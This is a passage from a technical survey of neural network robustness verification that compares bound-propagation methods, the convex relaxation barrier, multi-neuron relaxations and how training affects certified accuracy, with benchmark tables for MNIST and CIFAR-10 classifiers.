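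A looser intermediate bound would have helped CROWN here. With a range of −0.3 to 0.2 for the same neuron, it would have set α = 0 and certified the input. Tighter intermediate bounds always help the LP relaxation, but they don't always help a method that uses a rule of thumb to pick its lines, though they usually do.

Some pairs of relaxations have no fixed order of tightness. Salman and colleagues point out that the triangle relaxation is sometimes looser than the semidefinite one and sometimes tighter, for example when each layer has a single neuron.

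### Why the closest line to each neuron can loosen the output bound

In this example, CROWN enclosed each neuron as closely as possible. A straight line's average height over an interval is its height at the midpoint, so the valid line with the least area between it and the activation function is the one closest to the function at the midpoint. But the lowest margin often occurs where the neurons are at the ends of their ranges, and a line that fits well in the middle may fit badly there.

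The small sigmoid network from the previous section shows the effect. The inputs to its two hidden neurons range from −2 to 2. At 2, the sigmoid equals 0.881 and the least-area upper line is at 0.935. The tangent at 2 is exact there but much looser at the midpoint, where it is at 0.671 and the least-area line is at 0.527. The tangents still gave a higher bound on the output, 0.177 compared with −0.079 for the least-area lines. Zhang and colleagues then searched for the lines that maximise the output bound, and reached 0.307 with a mixture of the two kinds of line that neither rule would produce.

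A linear approximation is called network-wise tightest if no other gives a higher lower bound or a smaller upper bound on any score. Dominance follows almost directly from this definition, but the definition doesn't provide a way to find such an approximation. Gradient search can find one for networks with one hidden layer. With more layers, the problem is no longer convex, because the lines chosen in one layer determine the ranges in the next.

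For deeper networks, Zhang and colleagues' tool NeWise considers lines that are exact at one end of the range and picks those with the least area. They prove that this choice is network-wise tightest if each input pushes all the first-layer neurons in the same direction and all later weights are non-negative. Every neuron then reaches its maximum at the same corner of the box, where NeWise's upper lines are exact. Interval bounds on each separate score are exact in such networks for the same reason, so the theorem covers a fairly easy case. The restriction on the weights also lowers accuracy, which was only about 40% on CIFAR-10.

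In *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*, Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022) tried another rule for S-shaped activations (sigmoid, tanh and arctan). Where possible, their tool Ti-Lin draws the tangent at the value the neuron takes on the unperturbed input. They also derived least-volume bounds for max-pooling, an operation that outputs the largest of several inputs. The table counts wins by average certified radius. In the rows for Xiao and colleagues, each case is one network with one way of measuring the perturbation (ℓ₁, ℓ₂ or ℓ∞), and the radius is averaged over ten images.

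| Source | Tool | Rivals | Networks | Cases won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | NeWise | DeepCert, VeriNet, RobustVerifier | sigmoid, non-negative weights | 22 of 22 |
| Zhang and colleagues | NeWise | DeepCert, VeriNet | sigmoid, convolutional | 11 of 11 |
| Zhang and colleagues | NeWise | DeepCert, VeriNet | sigmoid, fully connected | 0 of 9 |
| Xiao and colleagues | VeriNet | DeepCert | S-shaped, MNIST | 47 of 60 |
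| Xiao and colleagues | Ti-Lin | DeepCert, VeriNet | S-shaped, MNIST | 58 of 60 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Ti-Lin | NeWise | S-shaped, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 99 of 105 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Ti-Lin | CNN-Cert, DeepPoly | ReLU with max-pooling | 39 of 39 |

On networks with weights of both signs, NeWise led by 0.6% to 36% on the convolutional networks and trailed by 5% to 12% on the fully connected ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weight sharing brings convolutional networks closer to meeting the conditions of their theorem, but they did not test this.

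Win counts also leave out how large the wins were and how they varied with network depth. VeriNet's 47 wins over DeepCert were small, at most about 2% on the networks with seven and eight layers. On the six-layer networks, DeepCert won all nine cases, by 7% to 19%. Someone who had tested only six-layer networks would have ranked DeepCert above VeriNet.

Ti-Lin's 99 wins over NeWise need a similar check, because all six of its losses were among the nine cases that used sigmoid networks with ℓ∞ budgets. NeWise was therefore the better tool on most of the sigmoid networks for the box-shaped regions that most robustness benchmarks use. Xiao and colleagues think that sigmoid outputs, which are never negative, push the trained weights towards non-negative values, where NeWise does best.

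On max-pooling networks, the neuron-wise rule did better in every comparison. With ℓ∞ budgets, Ti-Lin's average radius was 8% to 26% larger than DeepPoly's. These results are good evidence for using these bounds on similar networks, but they don't prove dominance.

### The convex relaxation barrier

However well a method chooses its lines, there is a ceiling on the result. The exact problem is to minimise the margin subject to h = ReLU(z) at every neuron. The smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU lies between the largest convex function below the graph and the smallest concave function above it, and is the triangle of the LP relaxation. Salman and colleagues call this the optimal layer-wise relaxation. Any method that relaxes the neurons one at a time in this way gives a bound L no better than the LP's:

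L ≤ L_LP ≤ M

On the worked network with x₃ = 1, L_LP is 1 − 3e and M is 1 − 2e. When e is between 1/3 and 1/2, the input is robust, but no method in this family can prove it, regardless of its choice of slopes or the speed of its solver.

Dual methods seem to avoid relaxation, because they can work from the exact constraints h = ReLU(z). They attach a multiplier to each constraint, add the multiplied violations to the margin, and minimise the total without enforcing the constraints. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound on the margin, so a dual method can stop early and still be sound.

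Salman and colleagues prove that the best dual bound is still equal to L_LP. Once the multipliers are fixed, the problem splits into a separate minimisation for each neuron, of a linear function of z and h over the graph of the ReLU. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex set containing it, which here is the triangle. The dual method therefore relaxes each neuron to its triangle. The result also covers sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling with non-overlapping windows. Primal and dual methods within this family can differ in speed and in how close they get to L_LP, but neither can give a tighter bound.

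"Optimal" here refers to each nonlinear layer, not to the whole network. The smallest convex set around the behaviour of the whole network would give M exactly, but *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) observes that finding this set is no easier than the original verification problem.

Salman and colleagues trace the looseness to three causes. The relaxation treats the inputs to a layer's neurons as if they ranged over a box, which loses some of the correlation between them. Loose intermediate bounds loosen the bounds in later layers, and each unstable ReLU adds its own error. On many of the networks they measured, the best result the relaxation allows was well below the exact answer.

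### Ways past the barrier

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues overcome the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time. The triangle relaxation relates a neuron's output h only to the weighted sum z. Theirs relates h to each input in that sum, and it is the tightest possible when those inputs range over a box.

On the worked network this closes the whole gap. The first neuron is h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Since neither input exceeds e, both of these hold:

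h₁ ≤ x₁ + e and h₁ ≤ x₂ + e

The upper line of the triangle, h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + e, is only the average of the bounds h₁ ≤ x₁ + e and h₁ ≤ x₂ + e. For the second neuron, h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the same reasoning gives h₂ ≤ e − x₂. Adding this to h₁ ≤ x₂ + e gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2e, so the margin is at least x₃ − 2e, which is the exact value.

The difficulty is that the number of inequalities grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a neuron. A neuron with two inputs needs at most two upper bounds of this kind, but one with ten can need 1,260. To avoid listing them all, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues use an algorithm that takes a candidate solution and finds an inequality the solution violates, or shows that there is none, in time proportional to the number of inputs. They used this algorithm to build an LP-based verifier and a faster one, FastC2V, that uses bound propagation. In their experiments,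 FastC2V verified more instances than the full LP over triangles, which no method subject to the barrier can beat.

Multi-neuron relaxations bound several outputs together. On the worked network they could add h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2e directly. In general, choosing which neurons to group and computing a valid constant for each inequality takes a lot of time for a whole network.

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, do it for only two or three neurons. Their method, PMNR, works as follows:

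1. Run DeepPoly to get single-neuron bounds. If these already settle the query, stop.
2. Score the unstable neurons with a rule adapted from branch and bound, choose the layer with the highest total, and take its two or three highest-scoring neurons.
3. Form joint inequalities whose coefficients are −1, 0 or 1. Each family has 4 combinations for two neurons and 20 for three.
4. Find a valid constant for each inequality. With two ReLUs, this means bounding all four combinations of active and inactive and keeping the loosest result.
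5. Add the inequalities to a linear program, tighten the bounds of the neurons, and repeat if this changed anything.

Shmuel and Katz prove that the method's bounds are at least as tight as the DeepPoly bounds it starts from, since it never replaces a bound with a looser one. In their small example, the network is safe if its output cannot be negative. DeepPoly gives a lower bound of −0.15, which is inconclusive, and eight joint inequalities raise it to 0.1, which proves the network safe. A fuller version that covers all the unstable neurons needs twelve inequalities and reaches the same bound.

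Splitting a neuron into cases, as branch and bound does, removes its relaxation error. But a verifier that runs out of time before splitting every unstable neuron is still limited by the relaxation in the remaining subproblems. Tighter relaxations are still useful inside branch and bound because they can settle a subproblem without further splitting.

### What a ranking leaves open

Even when one verifier's bounds are proven to dominate another's, the two may reach the same verdicts, because only the sign of the bound matters. On the small sigmoid network, the tangents already gave a proof, so raising the bound to 0.307 certified nothing new. If two verifiers certify different radii for an input, their verdicts differ only at budgets between those radii. VeriNet's and DeepCert's average radii on the smallest MNIST network were both below 0.008, so at a budget of 0.1 both would almost certainly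 certify no images.

A measured order may also fail to carry over to other weights, depths or budgets. Tang analysed the relaxation with parallel lines that DeepZ uses. For a ReLU neuron in the first layer with weights w and no constant, and boxes centred on standard normal inputs, the lower bound on its output is too low by an average of at least

(Φ(εκ) − ½) · ‖w‖₂ · (εκ − 1/(εκ))

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weights, and κ is the sum of their absolute values divided by that length. With d inputs, κ ranges from 1, when only one weight is nonzero, to √d, when all have the same size. For 784 weights of equal size, κ is 28, and the formula guarantees an average error of about 0.29‖w‖₂ at a budget of 0.05 and 1.2‖w‖₂ at 0.1. The same method can therefore be much looser on one network than on another with the same architecture.

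Tang also shows that the error can shrink or grow exponentially with depth. If every neuron in a layer of d neurons feeds every neuron in the next with weight 1/dᵖ, each layer multiplies the error by d¹⁻ᵖ. With 100 neurons per layer, the error shrinks tenfold per layer for p = 1.5 and grows tenfold for p = 0.5. But the network's true outputs shrink or grow at the same rate, so the relative error stays the same. This is a good reason not to compare absolute errors across depths, but it does not show that deeper networks are harder to certify.

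Tang also shows, more importantly for rankings, that on some networks tracing linear bounds all the way back to the input gives a looser bound than stopping partway, and that the gap can be arbitrarily large. For the margin 0.05 + ReLU(x), IBP stops at the ReLU's output and gives the exact minimum, while CROWN goes back through the ReLU and gives a bound that is 0.1 too low. If the margin were 0.05 + 100·ReLU(x), CROWN's bound would be 10 too low. A ranking from one set of networks is therefore a reason to expect the same order on similar networks, but anyone applying it to different ones should measure again.

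A ranking by tightness also doesn't show that the extra computation is worthwhile. Shmuel and Katz gave the verifier Marabou three different sets of starting bounds and let it continue with DeepPoly and case splitting, up to a limit of 14,100 seconds per query. On 272 queries about networks with piecewise linear activations, it solved 174 when starting from DeepPoly bounds, 245 with the partial multi-neuron method, and only 40 with the fuller version. The fuller version's bounds are probably the tightest of the three, but computing them took most of the time.

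The result was different on a network with bilinear and softmax layers, where the fuller version solved all 36 queries, the partial version solved 29, and DeepPoly solved 10. The fuller version averaged 6,485 seconds per solved query and the partial version 54, so with a one-hour limit the fuller version would probably have solved far fewer queries than the partial one.

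## How a network's training changes what a tighter bound is worth

Whether a tighter bound is worth the extra computation also depends on how the network was trained. Salman et al. and Li et al. both studied this by running verifiers of different tightness on networks trained in different ways. Their percentages are now mostly of historical interest because newer verifiers certify far more than the ones they used. Their designs are still good models for a comparison, and training still affects how much a tighter bound helps.

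### Four methods on the same small networks

Salman and colleagues measured robust error to find out how much the convex relaxation barrier matters in practice. Robust error is the share of test inputs that the network misclassifies somewhere in the box, including those it gets wrong without any perturbation. Attacks give a lower bound on this share, and 100% minus the certified accuracy gives an upper bound.

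They compared two relaxations. The greedy one, by Wong and Kolter, is a form of linear bound propagation. The optimal one is the LP over triangles, with further linear programs to find the tightest l and u that the relaxation allows for every hidden neuron. For exact answers they used Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer solver, limited to one hour per image. The experiments, including the radius searches described below, took more than 22 CPU-years and about 100 million solver runs.

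The table gives some of the results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. If the exact solver ran out of time on some images, the entry is a range that contains the true robust error.

| Training | Budget | Clean error | PGD attack | Exact solver | Optimal relaxation | Greedy relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
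| Normal | 0.05 | 2.05% | 53.37% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

The two normal rows describe one network. Each of the other rows describes a separate network, trained at the budget in that row.

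At a budget of 0.1, switching from the greedy to the optimal relaxation certified 975 more of the 10,000 test images on the adversarially trained network, but only 108 more on the certifiably trained one. The exact solver then certified another 2,722 on the first network and 279 on the second. It left 1,812 images undecided on the adversarially trained network but none on the certifiably trained networks.

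Loose intermediate bounds can't fully explain the large gaps. Salman and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, where every method starts with exact intermediate bounds. At a budget of 0.1, the optimal relaxation still gave an upper bound of 60.14%, compared with 30.81% from the exact solver.

### Why the same gain moves many verdicts or few

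A tighter lower bound changes the verdict on an input only if it rises from below zero to above it. Suppose a better verifier raises every bound by 0.5. If five of ten inputs had bounds between −0.4 and −0.1, the verifier certifies five more inputs. If only one did, it certifies one more, although the bounds tightened by the same amount.

Certified training leaves few inputs in that range. It minimizes a loss computed from the greedy bound, which pushes that bound above zero where possible. Most of the images that remain uncertified are not robust, so no sound verifier could certify them. On the certifiably trained network at 0.1, 79% of the images that the greedy relaxation failed to certify were not robust. On the adversarially trained network, at most 48% were not robust, which left thousands of robust images uncertified.

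The gain in tightness is probably also smaller on certifiably trained networks, because they tend to have fewer unstable neurons, as in Tjeng and colleagues' pair of MNIST networks. Separating this effect from the previous one requires both verifiers' margins on every input, not just their robust errors.

The two networks look much more alike in relative terms. The optimal relaxation removed 28% of the greedy relaxation's excess error on the certifiably trained network and between 18% and 26% on the adversarially trained one, a range that reflects the images the exact solver left undecided. The networks differed mainly in how much excess error the greedy relaxation had.

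The benefit of a tighter bound also depends on the perturbation budget. On the normally trained network, the optimal relaxation certified an extra 8.7% of the images at 0.02 and 10.2% at 0.03, but only 1.4% at 0.05, where even the exact solver certified 6%. Tightness would seem to matter little in a comparison on that network at 0.05, because very little can be proved within the time limit, and also on the certifiably trained network at 0.1, where the greedy relaxation already certifies nearly every image that is robust.

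At 0.3, the optimal relaxation came within 0.32 points of the exact answer on the certifiably trained network, while PGD was 2.56 points away. But the network misclassifies 39% of clean images, so few people would want to use it.

### Certified radii from ten images

In the second experiment, Salman and colleagues searched for the largest budget that each relaxation could certify and the smallest at which PGD succeeded, so they didn't have to choose a budget. They used ten random images per dataset. The table shows the percentage by which the certified budget fell below PGD's. Each range covers the medians for the networks in that row.

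| Dataset | Training | Networks | Greedy relaxation | Optimal relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normal | 10 | 53–84% | 46–79% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 10 | 36–85% | 33–79% |
| MNIST | Certified | 7 | 22–35% | 18–31% |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 4 | 40–59% | 33–52% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 4 | 35–51% | 25–43% |
| CIFAR-10 | Certified | 4 | 41–53% | 32–43% |

On MNIST, the radius found by PGD was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for normally and adversarially trained networks, and less than 1.5 times for certifiably trained ones. PGD overestimates the true radius, so part of each gap comes from the attack rather than the verifier.

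Certified training did not clearly narrow the gap on CIFAR-10. With the optimal relaxation, the certifiably trained network had a wider gap than the adversarially trained one on two of the four architectures. One likely reason is that the search went well beyond the training budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), since these networks' average certified radii were 1.5 to 2.8 times as large. Training had tightened the bound at 0.031, but the bound would not necessarily stay tight at much larger radii. Comparing radii can therefore miss much of the benefit of certified training, which certified accuracy at the training budget would show.

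The sample was small because the optimal relaxation is slow to compute. Salman and colleagues estimate that ten images on a network with 10,000 neurons would require solving about 100,000 linear programs, which would take 11 days on one processor.

If ten randomly chosen images all show a large gap, we can be 95% confident that at least 74% of the test set does too. The order of the relaxations follows from a proof, so it doesn't depend on the sample. But ten images give only a rough estimate of a median. The interval from the second-smallest value to the second-largest contains the true median with about 98% confidence, and the narrower interval from the third-smallest to the third-largest has only 89%. The results therefore support the claim that large gaps are common, but not a ranking of architectures whose medians differ by a few points.

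The search tolerance also limits the conclusions. Salman and colleagues stopped the slower searches once the change in budget fell below 5% of the greedy radius. They also tested an intermediate method, which takes its l and u from the greedy relaxation and solves the LP only for the final margin. On four of the seven certifiably trained MNIST networks, this method and the optimal relaxation have the same average radius. On three of those four, that average is exactly 5% above the greedy one, which is a single step of the search, so the true improvements could be almost twice as large and the two methods could differ by less than one step. A finer search on these networks would have been more informative than testing more networks.

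### Seventeen verifiers on fourteen networks

Li and colleagues tested many more verifiers and measured certified accuracy. They took seven CIFAR-10 architectures, with 50 to about 200,000 neurons, and trained each one twice at a budget of 8/255, once with PGD adversarial training and once with CROWN-IBP certified training. They ran 17 deterministic verifiers on 100 test images, with a 60-second limit per image, and counted timeouts as not certified.

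Each cell below gives the adversarially trained version first and the certifiably trained one second. A, B and D are convolutional networks.

| Verifier | Smallest network | A | B | D (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer programming | 19% / 27% | 0% / 34% | 0% / 36% | 0% / 0% |
| Branch and bound | 19% / 27% | 8% / 34% | 0% / 20% | 0% / 0% |
| LP relaxation | 15% / 27% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
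| CROWN | 15% / 27% | 8% / 33% | 1% / 20% | 0% / 0% |
| IBP | 0% / 27% | 0% / 34% | 0% / 35% | 0% / 28% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 22% / 28% | 34% / 34% | 33% / 39% | 41% / 31% |
| Clean accuracy | 33% / 31% | 44% / 46% | 53% / 48% | 66% / 46% |

IBP certified no images on any of the seven adversarially trained networks, but it certified between 25% and 38% of images on the certifiably trained ones. On network A, its certified accuracy equaled the accuracy under PGD attack, so no sound verifier could have certified more of those images. On network B, the mixed-integer solver certified only one more image than IBP. Tighter bounds raised certified accuracy by up to 19 points on the adversarially trained version of the smallest network, but did not raise it on the certifiably trained version.

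Li and colleagues conclude that complete verifiers are the best choice on small networks, and on the smallest network complete methods did certify four more images than CROWN. They also conclude that linear relaxations usually do best on larger networks, but this depends heavily on how the network was trained. IBP, which they count as a linear relaxation, clearly leads on the large certifiably trained networks. On adversarially trained networks, the only evidence for the conclusion is a single image on network B, and no verifier certified any images on three of the seven architectures.

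A verifier can score zero in this benchmark because it is too loose or too slow. The LP relaxation must have been too slow on the certified version of A. It is never looser than CROWN, which certified 33%, so with enough time it would have certified at least as many. A table like this should report timeouts separately from runs that finished without a proof.

Certified accuracy can mislead when used to compare networks, as with the two versions of network D. The certified version has a certified accuracy of 28%, compared with 0% for the adversarial version, but the adversarial version has higher clean accuracy and does better under PGD. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 41%.

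### Training for one verifier and checking with another

Li and colleagues attribute results like these to a mismatch between training and verifier. Each verifier works best on networks with a particular property, and training for one verifier doesn't necessarily produce the property another needs. Linear bounds and branch and bound work best on networks whose linear relaxations are tight, while IBP needs narrow intervals. CROWN-IBP training produces narrow intervals because it shifts from CROWN-IBP bounds to plain IBP bounds as training proceeds (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*).

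Another family of verifiers bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a change in the input can change the output. The simplest version multiplies one number per layer, and it certified no images on any of Li and colleagues' fourteen networks. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) retrained nine MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks to keep this product small. On eight of them, the same calculation then certified more of 200 test images than α-CROWN, β-CROWN or either of two extensions of β-CROWN with cutting planes. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, it certified 47.5% of the images and took 1.2 seconds to compute the constant, while β-CROWN certified 5% and averaged 289 seconds per image.

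The comparison's use of ℓ₂ perturbations also contributed to this reversal, because linear bound propagation is loose for them however the network is trained. Running the same verifiers on ordinary adversarially trained networks, with the same ℓ₂ budgets, would show how much of the difference comes from the training.

Networks labelled "adversarially trained" also differ considerably. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) computed the loss implied by IBP's bounds for several kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Attacks with more steps gave a lower IBP loss. As the training budget grew, the loss fell for PGD with five or ten steps but rose for a single-step method. A comparison should therefore specify the attack, its number of steps and the training budget.

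Networks trained only on the IBP loss are easy to verify with IBP, but they lose a lot of clean accuracy. De Palma and colleagues explain that newer certified training methods combine adversarial attacks with IBP and rely on branch and bound to verify the trained networks. One of these methods, MTL-IBP, trains on a weighted average of the adversarial and IBP losses.

Tight verifiers are still useful for these hybrid networks. This year's verification competition included six networks trained with MTL-IBP because, as Ladner and colleagues report, complete verification of them takes so much computation. To find instances over a wide range of difficulty, the benchmark's proposer first ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The 2019 results do not show that a bound that takes little computation is good enough for every certifiably trained network.

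### Newer verifiers and newer comparisons

On some adversarially trained networks, newer verifiers have closed most of the gap that Salman and colleagues found. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduced BICCOS, which turns subproblems that branch and bound has already proved into extra constraints for the remaining ones. On an adversarially trained convolutional network for MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3, an older multi-neuron verifier certified 44.5% of the images, β-CROWN 71% and BICCOS 75.5%. Attacks put the upper limit at 76.5%, so a tighter verifier could gain at most one more percentage point.

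The gap is still wide on a larger CIFAR-10 network, CNN-B-Adv, at a budget of 2/255. BICCOS certified 54.5%, compared with 47.5% for β-CROWN and an upper limit of 65%. Figures from separate papers may not be directly comparable, because they can use different test images. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) notes that its test images had an upper limit of 62%, while those in an earlier paper had 65%. This three-point difference is larger than one verifier's two-point lead over another in the earlier paper.

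These comparisons vary the verifier much more than the training. In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) varied both, running CROWN, α-CROWN and β-CROWN on networks with standard, adversarial and IBP training. Their figures don't support their conclusion that IBP training works on MNIST but fails on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training does much better. They report that β-CROWN verified their IBP-trained MNIST network on 18% of images at a perturbation budget of 0.01 and 78% at 0.08. The larger budget includes every perturbation the smaller one allows, so any proof at 0.08 also holds at 0.01, and the verified share can't rise with the budget for a fixed set of images. They drew 512 random images for each budget, which could explain a difference of a few points but not 60.

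In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the IBP network was trained with a perturbation budget of 2/255 and the adversarial one with 8/255, so differences between them may come from the budget as well as the training method. IBP training also worked on CIFAR-10 in Li and colleagues' benchmark, at a budget about four times the largest that Deshmukh and colleagues tested.

A sound version of this comparison can start from existing networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the CORA benchmark, which uses one ReLU architecture with seven layers of 250 neurons. For each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), it includes networks trained with standard training, IBP training and set-based training, another method meant to make verification easier. The benchmark's time limit is deliberately short, so a test of how much the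 slower, tighter verifiers can prove would need a longer one.

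## Computing certified accuracy and reading the result

To measure certified accuracy, a researcher has to sort the test inputs into four groups: misclassified, broken by an attack, proved robust, and undecided. Most inputs are quick to sort, but a small share can use up nearly all the computing time. The usual procedure therefore deals with the quick ones first:

1. Choose the test inputs, the budget and the time limit before seeing any results.
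2. Run the network on the unperturbed inputs and set aside those it misclassifies.
3. Attack the rest, and set aside every input for which the attack finds a misclassified point in the box.
4. Run the fastest verifier on what remains, then a slower and tighter one on the inputs still undecided, and so on. Finish with a complete verifier if the network is small enough.
5. Count every input that is still undecided at the time limit as not certified.
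6. Report clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, certified accuracy, the number of timeouts and the total time.

Misclassified inputs, which were set aside early, still count in the denominator of certified accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network discussed below classifies 83.54% of the test images correctly, and a verifier certifies 66.04% of the full test set. Dividing by the correctly classified images alone would give 79%, which isn't comparable with other published figures.

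Many networks begin by dividing each pixel value by a standard deviation. If the verifier works on the scaled values, the user has to divide the perturbation budget by the same number. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a budget of 2/255 becomes 8/255, so a user who forgets the conversion verifies a box with a quarter of the intended width.

### Ten inputs to count by hand

The three-input network from the tightness comparison can serve as a small test set. At e = 0.3, its exact worst-case margin is x₃ − 0.6, linear bounds give x₃ − 0.9, and IBP gives x₃ − 1.2. Take ten inputs that differ only in x₃:

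| x₃ | Exact | Linear bounds | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | not robust | undecided | undecided |
| 0.7, 0.8 | proved | undecided | undecided |
| 1.0, 1.1 | proved | proved | undecided |
| 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.4 | proved | proved | proved |
| Certified | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Without a perturbation the margin is x₃, so the network classifies all ten inputs correctly. An attack that reaches x₁ = 0.3, x₂ = 0 makes the network misclassify the input with x₃ = 0.5. IBP certifies five of the remaining nine, and linear bounds certify two more. Branch and bound has to run only on the inputs with x₃ = 0.7 and x₃ = 0.8, and it certifies both. The certified accuracy is 90%, the same as running branch and bound on all ten inputs.

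The three methods' scores depend heavily on which inputs are in the test set. If we replace 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1 with 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.2, every method certifies nine inputs. If we replace them with 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.55, every method certifies five. In both cases, the linear bound is still 0.3 below the exact value on every input, and IBP's is 0.6 below.

A sound verifier fails to certify a robust input exactly when the gap between the input's worst-case margin and the verifier's bound is at least as large as the margin itself. Here linear bounds fail to certify robust inputs with margins up to 0.3, and IBP fails on those with margins up to 0.6. Equal scores therefore mean only that the methods agreed on every test input or that their disagreements cancelled out.

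### What the attack adds

The attack saves time by removing inputs that no sound verifier could certify. It also supplies the upper limit on certified accuracy. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, publish all three accuracies side by side. These are some of their results for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255:

| Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
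|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |

The true robust accuracy of each network lies between the last two columns. This range is 0.11 points (11 of the 10,000 test images) for the IBP network and 3.28 points for the MTL-IBP network. For the PGD network, the range is so wide that we can infer almost nothing about robustness from the certified figure.

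The attack should be as strong as possible, because a weak one leaves the range wider than necessary. Mao and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, on the adversarially trained networks. They attacked the certifiably trained ones with PGD and a branch-and-bound verifier's search for counterexamples, a combination they found slightly stronger on such networks. A report should name the attack for the same reason it names the verifier.

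### Running verifiers in sequence

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) studies the fourth step of the procedure. Its cascade counts an input as certified as soon as any one verifier proves it robust, so its certified accuracy is at least as high as that of the best verifier in it. This holds only if all the verifiers are sound, since a false proof from any one would count toward the total.

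The saving is easy to estimate for two verifiers. Let T₁ and T₂ be their average times per input, and let p be the share of inputs that the faster one certifies. The cascade then takes about

T₁ + (1 − p)·T₂

per input, so running the faster verifier first saves time if T₁ < p·T₂.

Maleki and colleagues' main example is an MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons and a perturbation budget of 0.1. Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation certified 42% of the inputs in negligible time. A semidefinite relaxation certified 88% but averaged 329 minutes per input on a six-core processor. Running the two methods in sequence also certified 88% and reduced the average to 191 minutes. PGD found adversarial examples for 10% of the inputs, leaving 2% undecided.

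The reported 191 minutes is 58% of 329, which is what the formula gives when T₁ is zero. The other times reported for the two-stage cascade also match the formula, so they look calculated rather than measured. The calculation assumes that the inputs left for the slower verifier take the average time. That may be roughly right for a semidefinite solver, but with branch and bound the leftover inputs tend to be the slow ones, so the real saving will be smaller.

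Maleki and colleagues also report savings of about 80% on a second network. But the semidefinite verifier's certified accuracy and running time are the same for both networks at all four budgets, with running times matching to a hundredth of a minute. This is very unlikely for two separately trained networks, so the savings on the second network need checking.

More stages can also make a cascade slower. Maleki and colleagues split the semidefinite verifier into three versions with progressively more constraints. At a budget of 0.25, the loosest version certified nothing, and the middle and full versions each certified 22%. Running all three in sequence took 206 minutes per input, compared with 156 for the full version alone and 66 for the middle version alone. Their table incorrectly lists the 32% slowdown relative to the full version as a speedup. Trying each version on a few inputs first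 would have shown which versions to drop.

A cascade can save more time by passing only the remaining rival classes to the next verifier, instead of the whole input. To certify an MNIST digit, nine rivals have to be ruled out, but different verifiers can rule out different ones. On one image of an eight, a looser version of the semidefinite relaxation ruled out every rival except "two", where its bound on the margin was −0.036. The full version raised the bound to 0.179. At roughly 35 minutes per rival, running the full version only on "two" would have saved more than four hours on this image.

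How much the slowest stage, branch and bound, adds depends on the network and the perturbation budget. Kaulen and colleagues screen networks with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, in that order, and use α,β-CROWN for the final figures. They cite results for two CIFAR-10 networks trained with MTL-IBP. At 2/255, CROWN certified 51.35% of the images and branch and bound certified 63.24%. At 8/255, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%.

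Leaving out the slow stage can also change the order of the networks. Kaulen and colleagues compared rankings by CROWN and by complete verification, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the two orders are the same. The correlation was 0.98 for twelve MTL-IBP networks at 8/255, but 0.33 for ten at 2/255. They calculated it only for networks that had done well in the screening, so agreement across all networks may differ. Still, a ranking by CROWN alone is not dependable at 2/255.

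Cascades are a good way to score a network, but they can't be used to compare the verifiers inside them, because the slower ones never run on the inputs that the faster ones certify. For that comparison, each verifier should run separately on every input that survived the attack.

### Timeouts and the order of two networks

Timeouts can leave it unclear which of two networks has the higher robust accuracy, even when their certified accuracies are far apart. This happens in the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, which supplied the six MTL-IBP networks in this year's competition. Ladner and colleagues report the results of running α,β-CROWN on each network's full test set, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The last column gives the range that contains the true robust accuracy, from the certified accuracy to the certified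 accuracy plus the timeouts.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean | Certified | Timeouts | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
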